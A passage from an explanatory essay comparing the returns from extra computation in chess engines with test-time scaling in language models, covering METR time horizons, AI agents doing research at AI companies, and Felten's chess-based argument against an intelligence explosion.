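| MATH (competition problems), Pythia-160M | 1 to 10,000 | 0.27% to 57% | 81 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B, perfect verifier | 100 to 10,000 | 82.9% to 98.4% | 67 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B, vote or scoring network | 100 to 10,000 | 40.5% to 41.4% | 1 |

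Llama gains 67 points per doubling with a perfect verifier, which is within the range of the chess rule, but the same model making the same attempts gains only about 1 point without one. For MATH, the perfect verifier was the answer key, which nobody has for a new problem. The 67-point figure is also rough, because the test had 128 problems and only two remained unsolved at the end.

The gain per doubling on SWE-bench Lite shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Brown and colleagues report that five attempts solved 29.6% of the problems, so each doubling gained about 60 points up to five attempts and 34 from five to 250. Chess engines show a similar decline.

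Across most of the tests, a simple formula fits the share of problems solved, c, after k attempts:

−ln(c) = A / k^b

Krajewski and colleagues' formula for training compute has the same form. When c is close to 100%, each doubling of attempts adds about 120 × b log-odds points. Models of the same family have curves with similar slopes, so a better model starts further along the curve but gains about as much from each doubling. The formula does not fit every case. Eight models from the Pythia family have no curve because they solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

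Real verifiers make mistakes too. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the supplied tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could pass the same repair on one run and fail it on the next. When a model makes hundreds of attempts, some wrong repairs will pass by luck.

### Spending the computation where it helps

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise their own answers or to score each step of a solution. To get training data for the scoring, they had the model complete partly finished solutions many times each and recorded how often it reached the right answer. These completions serve the same purpose as playouts in Go.

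Snell and colleagues then sorted 500 MATH questions into five levels of difficulty. On easy questions, revising one answer often worked better than starting again, while trying several different approaches could help on harder ones. Choosing the best method for each level matched the results of simple repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the computation. Using computation better was therefore worth up to two doublings, much as better chess software replaces faster hardware. This saving doesn't count the computation needed to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question.

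They also compared the small model with one about fourteen times larger, giving both the same total computation. Extra inference compute often worked better on questions the small model could sometimes solve. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and a larger model was more effective. As with Hex, the better choice also depends on how many questions the model will answer.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

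OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, trained by rewarding successful reasoning. Two charts show its accuracy on AIME, a difficult school mathematics exam, rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. One chart varies the computation spent on this training, and the other varies the computation spent on each answer. The horizontal axes have no numbers, so outsiders can only roughly estimate the gain per doubling from the charts.

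The results for voting are more useful because they include the number of attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 12 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 14 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 16 |

All three gains are far below the chess range. They are averages over six doublings, and most of the improvement probably came early. In his lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026), Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's leading reasoning researchers, says voting stops helping before 100 attempts. When OpenAI instead used a trained network to choose among 1,000 of o1's answers, the score rose to 93%, a gain of about 26 points per doubling.

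A verifier made more difference in a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training in programming attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The model averaged 156 points when its 50 submissions were picked at random and scored 213 when they were chosen carefully. With the limit raised to 10,000, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without any selection beforehand. The contest's judging system did the selecting instead, and human contestants could not have used it this way because of the 50-submission limit.

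The jump from GPT-4o's 9.3% to o1's 74.4% is a gain of about 580 log-odds points, more than any of these votes produced. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from their ability to reason for longer, and less from better reasoning at the same length. But we don't know how many more tokens o1 used, so we can't convert this jump into a gain per doubling.

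Longer reasoning and repeated attempts also take different amounts of time. A model has to write its reasoning in order, but many copies can make attempts at once. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. Longer reasoning reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, while voting among repeated attempts could reach it up to 1.6 times faster. Chess programmers face a similar choice between a faster processor and more processors.

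### Language models playing chess

Chess allows a direct comparison because a language model's results against a fixed opponent convert to real Elo points. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini at three levels of reasoning effort against the weakest setting of the engine Dragon.

| Effort | Tokens per move | Score | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
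| Low | 680 | 30.3% | |
| Medium | 2,156 | 53.8% | 103 |
| High | 5,695 | 61.1% | 37 |

The average gain is 73 Elo points per doubling of tokens, just above the chess rule. But each score comes from only 27 to 40 games and could easily be wrong by 100 points. The score for high effort also leaves out six games in which the model failed to answer within ten minutes. Counting those as losses lowers it to 50%, slightly below the score for medium effort. An older model, o3-mini, gained about 160 points per doubling between low and medium effort.

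Parallel attempts improved play much less. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini suggest moves to another copy, which made the final choice. Using five suggestions worked no better than using three, and neither worked much better than one copy at medium effort. No copy could reliably identify the best suggestion, which is the same problem as in mathematics without an answer key.

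Small changes in the set-up mattered more than any doubling of computation. By default, the model had to request the board and the list of legal moves. When the prompt included both from the start, o4-mini at low effort scored 97% against an opponent that moved at random, up from 73%, a gain of about 400 Elo points.

Newer models appear on a public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which includes models released up to November 2026. It lists each model's average cost per game, which is a rough measure of the computation used.

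| Model and change in effort | Rating | Rise in cost | Gain per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low to medium | 188 to 516 | 2.3 times | 274 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium to high | 516 to 681 | 3.6 times | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium to high | 2,037 to 2,178 | 3.5 times | 78 |
| GPT-5.5, low to extra high | 523 to 501 | about 8 times | −7 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gains less from the second increase in effort than from the first, as a chess engine would. But a rating based on fifty games can be off by well over 100 points, so only the model's overall rise from low to high effort is reliable. GPT-5.5 does not clearly improve at any of its four effort levels, although the recorded costs leave out some usage. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating rises from 1,225 at low effort to 1,587 at high effort, then falls to 1,495 at the highest setting, but that drop is small enough to be due to chance.

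Part of the early gain comes from making fewer illegal moves rather than from playing better chess. chessbenchllm gives a model one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b is rated more than 200 points below a program that picks legal moves at random. The share of its moves that are legal on the first try rises from 95.2% at low effort to 99.2% at high effort, which by itself prevents many losses. Chess engines never make illegal moves, so none of their gain per doubling comes from avoiding them.

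Training can also replace a great deal of reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does not reason before answering, is rated 1,643 on the leaderboard, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at any setting, and costs under four cents a game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2,630 for a version of Meta's Llama trained on chess data. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is rated 1,334 at $1.63 a game, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, from November 2026, reaches about 2,240 at medium effort for 35 cents. Even with wide margins of error, that gain of about 900 points in a year and a half is larger than the gain from most increases in effort, and the newer model costs about a fifth as much per game.

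A large token allowance does not guarantee good moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether models can find the single best move in each of 100 new positions. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles, while a player rated 2,035 solved 75% of a sample of 20. The test's current version allows up to a million tokens per puzzle.

### Thinking time and model size in poker

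Noam Brown's interest in longer reasoning began with poker. For years, research teams competed by building larger and larger models of the game. In 2015 a program from Brown's team at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the standard minimum bet) per hundred hands. The team's next program used much more computation to work out its play during each hand and beat professionals in 2017.

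In a 2024 talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Latent Space's notes to an interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, give a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 between model size and inference compute.

These ratios do not show how much a doubling of thinking time is worth. The talk compares a program that answers almost instantly with one that searches for 20 seconds, so the difference spans many doublings, and the first ones may have produced most of the gain. The factor of 100,000 in model size is about 17 doublings, and it may be so large because larger models helped very little in poker rather than because thinking helped enormously. The exchange was far more even in Hex, where ten times the training replaced about fifteen times the search.

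### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More search makes a chess program stronger on average, though it occasionally leads to a worse move. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), however, describes tasks on which language models become less accurate as they reason for longer. One kind of task is a simple counting question surrounded by irrelevant numbers. A model that ignores these numbers when it answers briefly may find a way to use them when it reasons for longer.

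The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning also did little harm on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so increasing a model's size and lengthening its reasoning seem to cause different failures.

Training can remove at least some of the harm from longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and training on correct answers alone gave erratic results. When the training also rewarded good reasoning and penalised unnecessary length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. For such a task, further doubling may not help after the first few dozen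 tokens.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

Ord thinks that charts like OpenAI's make the returns look better than they are. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he notes that each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation, so a straight line means that steady progress requires exponentially more computation. The curves for plain repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. The shape of o1's curve is therefore no evidence that it reasons more efficiently than a model that makes repeated attempts, although Ord guesses that it does.

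Ord's main example is o3's score of 88% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, compared with 32% for o1. The best o3 result used more than 1,000 times as much computation as o1 at its lowest setting, and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. Ord assumed that costs would fall by a factor of four each year, so o3 would take about five years to match the human price. In April 2025 the estimate for o3's cheaper setting rose from $20 to $200 a task, and Ord (2025) inferred that the expensive setting had cost about $30,000 a task.

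Costs have probably fallen faster than Ord assumed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year for a given level of ability, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in four to six years. At the thirteenfold rate that Roodman and Bye found, the gap would close in under four years. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

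Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection. A model uses more tokens on a week's work than on a single question, but a person would also need more hours. The article therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same work. By this definition, o3's result on ARC-AGI clearly qualifies, but higher spending on longer tasks may not.

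Chess programs overtook the world champion despite logarithmic returns, so such returns are not necessarily a sign of failure. However, chess programmers got most of their doublings from computers that became faster at about the same price, while someone who doubles a language model's reasoning today pays twice as much.

A very large budget can matter even when the gain per doubling is modest. Noam Brown notes that tests for dangerous abilities usually spend less than $100, while a government could spend $10 million, a difference of between 16 and 17 doublings. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time on the small budget and gains 42 log-odds points per doubling, as on SWE-bench Lite, the large budget would raise its success rate to about 50%. If it gains only 1 point per doubling, as Llama did without a verifier, the rate would still be about 2%. Both calculations extend the curves far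 beyond the data, but they show how much a forecast depends on whether the task has a reliable check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs have an unusually good verifier. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program checks every step and rejects any that are false. A search for proofs can therefore use thousands of attempts without anyone having to read them all, although people still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

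A striking example is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents were copies of a model that could run code and send each other messages. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. They used about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

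Even here, only the last part of the work had a perfect verifier, the Lean check. During the search, the agents had to judge which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing, just as a chess program relies on its evaluation function until it finds a checkmate.

We cannot calculate a gain per doubling from this success because there was only one run. A model with a 10% chance of success could have produced the same result as a model with a 90% chance. Nobody knows whether 5,000 agents, or even 1,000, would have been enough. OpenAI also worked on other famous problems and moved agents from them to Navier–Stokes when it began to look promising, so Navier–Stokes received the largest budget partly because of its prospects.

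The amount of computation wasn't the only thing that changed during the run. OpenAI replaced the model with a version that had been trained further, gave the agents its solution to a related problem about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, and passed the most useful ideas from one group to another. The Euler problem took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes problem would have taken about 180 times as many agent-hours. But the two problems differ in difficulty, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of a larger budget on the same problem.

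To measure the gain, someone would have to run the same model on a set of similar open problems, using several amounts of computation on each. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. At that price, attempting ten such problems, once with that much computation and once with half as much, would cost nearly $100 million.

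## Long projects and research: work without a clean search

A program can check a mathematical proof step by step. But most of the work that forecasters care about, such as developing a drug, running a company or doing AI research, takes weeks or years and produces results that people have to judge. This work lacks much of what makes chess a clean search.

In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company wants the next language model to admit more often that it does not know something. An AI agent, a language model that can run code and use other tools, does the project for her.

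### Where a research project differs from chess

A chess program can list every legal move, but the agent can't list every idea it could try. It could change the training text, reward the model for expressing doubt, teach the model to look up facts, or try something nobody has thought of. Doubling the computation lets the agent examine more ideas, but only those it proposes.

A chess program also knows exactly which position follows each move, but the agent has to train a model to find out what a new reward does. Training a full-size model for every idea would take far too much compute, so the agent trains small ones. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

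The results also take time to arrive. Suppose the agent thinks for one day about each idea and then waits three days for a training run. Doubling its thinking speed shortens the cycle from 4 days to 3.5, the next doubling shortens it to 3.25, and no amount of thinking speed gets it below 3. More chips would let it test several ideas at once, but that is a different use of computation from thinking faster.

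Scoring is the hardest part. If the agent counts how often a model says "I don't know", a model that says nothing else gets full marks. A better test would mix questions the model can answer with questions it cannot. Even then, the company learns whether customers are better off only months after release, when many other things about the model have changed too. The project provides evidence from one release, whereas a chess program can be tested on millions of finished games.

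Parts of the project are still fairly clean. The agent has to write the training code, and automatic tests can catch many of its mistakes. Most measurements of AI on long tasks come from work of this kind.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of them, times their work, and then runs each model on the same tasks.

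As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In log-odds points, the curve is a straight line:

log-odds points = s × log2(h / t)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and s is the number of points the model gains when a task is half as long. Suppose h is four hours and s is 120. The model then completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

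The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The table combines METR's (2026) estimates from the January 2026 version of the test with a later estimate reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so its current figures for the older models differ somewhat.

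| Model | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In the January version, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

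The test then had too few hard tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The new tests include much longer tasks, and some abilities still followed an exponential trend, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

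The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

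But a steady doubling time does not mean steady progress in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

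### From growth per year to growth per doubling

METR's doubling times measure growth over calendar time. They combine the effects of larger training runs, better methods and more computation per task, so they don't isolate the effect of any one of these. Lines fitted to decades of chess ratings have the same problem.

Capability indices can be used to estimate roughly the effect of training compute alone. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. In the Llama models, doubling training compute added about 2.8 index points. Together, these figures imply that doubling training compute with unchanged methods multiplies the horizon by about 1.5, so doubling the horizon would take about 3.4 times as much compute.

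Training compute has recently doubled 2.3 times a year, which alone would double the horizon about 1.3 times a year. The horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023, so larger training runs would account for a little under half of its growth. The calculation with the index gave a similar share, but the two results don't independently support each other because both depend on the same few Llama models. Those models were also far weaker than the ones that can do day-long tasks.

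METR's results for GPT-5 allow another rough estimate of the gain from inference compute. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If someone could keep the best of six, GPT-5 would complete about two thirds of these tasks, compared with about half on a single attempt. Going from one attempt to six takes 2.6 doublings of compute, so the gain of 120 log-odds points works out to 47 per doubling, close to the 42 from repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite.

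Keeping the best of several attempts requires a way to score them automatically. The hypothetical project has none, so if six attempts produced six reports, each recommending a different change to the model, someone would still have to decide which recommendation to trust.

### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes its list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. These conditions are close to those of clean search. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers, which goes too far, since software companies do have many tasks like these.

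Agents did worse on tasks that METR rated as messier. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since a colleague might refuse to use code that passes every test.

Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes. METR also found similar exponential trends in several of these areas, so models can be far behind in one area and still improve there about as fast as in the others.

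The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### AI doing AI research

AI companies now publish figures on research by their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed without help.

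| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in log-odds points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 182 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 223 |

For the shorter tasks, the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85, or about 180 Elo points. At the chess rate, that gain would take about three doublings of computer speed.

The growth in agents' working time can't be used to calculate a gain per doubling of computation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the working time of agents per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October, or about 3.5 doublings. Dividing 182 by 3.5 gives 52 points per doubling, which is inside the chess range. But researchers were running more agents on more tasks, which does not show that each task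 received more computation. The agents also used newer models by October, and the 182 points and the 11-fold rise cover different periods.

The tasks may also have changed, since researchers choose what to delegate, as OpenAI warns. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers moved a tenth of all their tasks from the second kind to the first, the average success rate would rise by more than 5 percentage points even if the agents did not improve.

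Agents do not always succeed more often at work that a program could score more easily. Tests can check much of the code for serving models, yet agents do badly at it. Good writing is hard to score, but agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Mistakes in a summary may just be easier to miss than mistakes in code that has to run. TechRadar notes that work can look finished and still need a lot of correction.

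People also still supply most of the ideas. The invented project belongs to post-training, and OpenAI's post-training researchers credited people with every key idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers on the earlier stage of training said they had developed some ideas for the newer model in conversation with an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's September data, agents did more at every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning.

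Completing more tasks successfully need not speed up progress overall. OpenAI also recorded more research activity, but TechRadar points out that this alone does not show that science is moving faster. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only a little above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the period since late 2024. Help Net Security mentions that a shortage of computing power could hold progress back, as could work that is hard to automate, which may take up a growing share of researchers' time.

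Anthropic's figures suggest a much larger speed-up. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks there and estimated that its models' scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of this to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the scores may overstate the real improvement because they come from tasks that are easy to verify. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report.

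### Slower progress or missing measurements?

All this may mean that gains from computation carry over to real research, only more slowly. Naam argues from the companies' own data that progress is slow. After adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from those benchmarks.

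How slow the growth looks depends on the success rate one chooses. If we draw a straight line through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, we get these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, while the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter. Agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones, which made the line flatter. Two points per month is very little data, and the 80% figures are well outside the range of the data. But the pattern would fit a workplace where some short tasks fail for reasons that a better model cannot fix, such as missing information.

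The other reading, which has more support, is that nobody has measured the relation. Every figure from the companies compares different models at different times, on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The success rate understates the improvement if researchers give better agents harder problems, and overstates it if they learn to avoid the agents' weaknesses. There is good evidence that agents do worse at messy work than at clean work, but hardly any about how much a doubling of computation improves their performance on either.

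### The experiment that would decide

To measure the gain, someone would have to give one fixed model the same research projects with different computing budgets and have experts compare the results without knowing the budgets. For example, the model could do a hundred projects, including the one on admitting ignorance, once with $1,000 of computation and once with $10,000, and the experts would pick the better report in each pair.

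A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. If each doubling were worth 60 points, as in chess, experts should prefer the larger budget's report in about 76% of the pairs. If it were worth 30, they should prefer it in 64%, and if it were worth nothing, in 50%. With a hundred projects, the margin of error would be 8 to 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these cases, though only barely for the first two. The computation would cost $1.1 million, about as much as 460 days of agent use by OpenAI's median researcher at the October rate. The company would also have to test some of the recommendations in full-size models, because experts can prefer a convincing report to a correct one.

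METR ran a similar test on a cleaner problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each model had up to $10,000 for its own running costs and experiments. People needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make training 1% faster. Two of the main contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

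METR looked for the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The budget ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

For $3,300, a person would make training about 1.3% faster. Only Opus 4.8 improved it by that much, so it must have been the model that matched people up to $3,300. Tripling its spending to $10,000 added only about 0.2 percentage points, while people would have reached about 4% at that budget. The figures are rounded and METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but they suggest that the model made most of its improvement long before it had spent the full budget.

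The contest is scored automatically by training time, so it tests the search for ideas but not the judgement of results. The contest's maintainer reviewed the models' ideas and thought that about 70% were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. This review was not a blind comparison between budgets.

METR's task of designing new AI tests is closer to the invented project, because people graded the results. But the model's success rate was zero, which has no finite log-odds, and if a larger budget also produced nothing useful, we couldn't tell whether the model had come any closer to succeeding. The experiment would need projects on which the model already does good work some of the time, or graders who can rank failures.

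## The argument from chess against an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better one, which could design a better one still, so Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Sceptics often cite the relation between computer speed and chess strength in reply. They argue that if each doubling of computation adds only a fixed amount of ability, each round of self-improvement will contribute too little to the next for an explosion to occur.

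### Felten's argument

The computer scientist Ed Felten set out this answer in January 2018, in a series of posts for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Felten notes that a savings account earning 1% a year grows exponentially, but nobody would call that a wealth explosion. Computing power has grown much faster, about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but has still changed society only gradually. Felten attributes this to sharply diminishing returns from using computing power to improve the things people care about, such as health.

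The example from AI is chess. On Felten's graph, the best programs' ratings rise in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. Ratings rose about 50 points a year and computing capacity doubled about every 18 months, so each doubling added about 75 points if hardware accounts for the whole rise. If algorithms improved just as fast, each doubling of the two combined added only about 38 points.

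Felten then supposes that designing machines is like chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its ability to design other machines. In that case, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion. Felten does not claim to know that machine design works this way, but finds it very plausible and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

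One supporting claim is weaker. In the first post of the series, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten says that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the human population's annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and 1%. He expects growth to run into limits eventually, but there is a precedent for growth accelerating over a long period.

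### Where the formula comes from

Write I for a machine's intelligence and T for time. Felten assumes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = c × log I

where c is a constant. A machine with I = 1,000,000 then improves only twice as fast as one with I = 1,000, because the logarithm rises from 3 to 6.

The solution is close to T log T. If c is 1 and the logarithms are natural, I = T log T grows at a rate of log T + 1. The equation requires a rate of log I, which is log T + log(log T). Both rates are close to log T when T is large, so T log T approximately satisfies the equation.

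The equation takes from chess the assumption that design ability rises with the logarithm of intelligence. Its other assumption, which does not come from chess, is that a given amount of design ability adds a fixed amount to I each year, however large I already is. But chip designers increased the number of transistors by a percentage each year, not by a fixed number, which is why computing capacity grew exponentially.

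The percentage did become harder to achieve. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher whose paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* also uses the chess evidence, cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period. We can describe such a trend by supposing that a given percentage improvement takes I^β times as much design work:

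dI/dt = c × I^(1−β) × design ability

For chips, β is about 0.2, because 3,000,000^0.2 is roughly 20. Felten's equation has β = 1, so a given percentage improvement becomes a thousand times harder when I is a thousand times larger.

| How fast improvement gets harder | Design ability grows with log I | Design ability grows in proportion to I |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (β = 0) | faster than exponential | infinite in a finite time |
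| As for chips (β = 0.2) | about (T log T)^5 | infinite in a finite time |
| As Felten assumes (β = 1) | about T log T | exponential |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so those entries mean only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equation stopped it.

If β = 0, intelligence grows faster than exponentially even though design ability rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. If β = 0.2, growth is much faster than under Felten's formula but not explosive. The near-linear growth therefore depends on how quickly improvement gets harder, which chess ratings don't measure. If improvement gets harder at all, the absence of an explosion depends on the logarithmic relation between intelligence and design ability. In the right-hand column, where a machine twice as intelligent does twice as much design work, the middle row is also explosive.

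### Is Elo the natural scale?

Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo ratings is really exponential growth in quality. Felten's reply, *Singularity Skepticism 3*, calls the alternative scale ExpElo. ExpElo replaces each rating with its exponential, like the odds scale Arpad Elo could have published, and gives the same predictions as Elo for every game.

Felten grants that one can redraw any linear trend as an exponential one in this way, so the issue is which scale best matches what we mean by intelligence at a task. For chess, Felten chooses Elo. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it in this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Felten adds that the choice of scale will soon stop mattering for chess, because programs are close to the rating of perfect play.

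Sami Liedes answered in the comments that we have only an order of players from worse to better, and that any numbers attached to that order are arbitrary, so their growth is no evidence of a general trend. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess but said that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a system gets wrong.

But error rates have the same problem. As another commenter pointed out, a pupil who scores 75% on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than one who scores 50%. For language models, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of prediction error, so halving the error doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of training compute, and doubling it takes about a million times as much compute. There is no such simple rule for doubling progress when it is measured as a fall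 in error.

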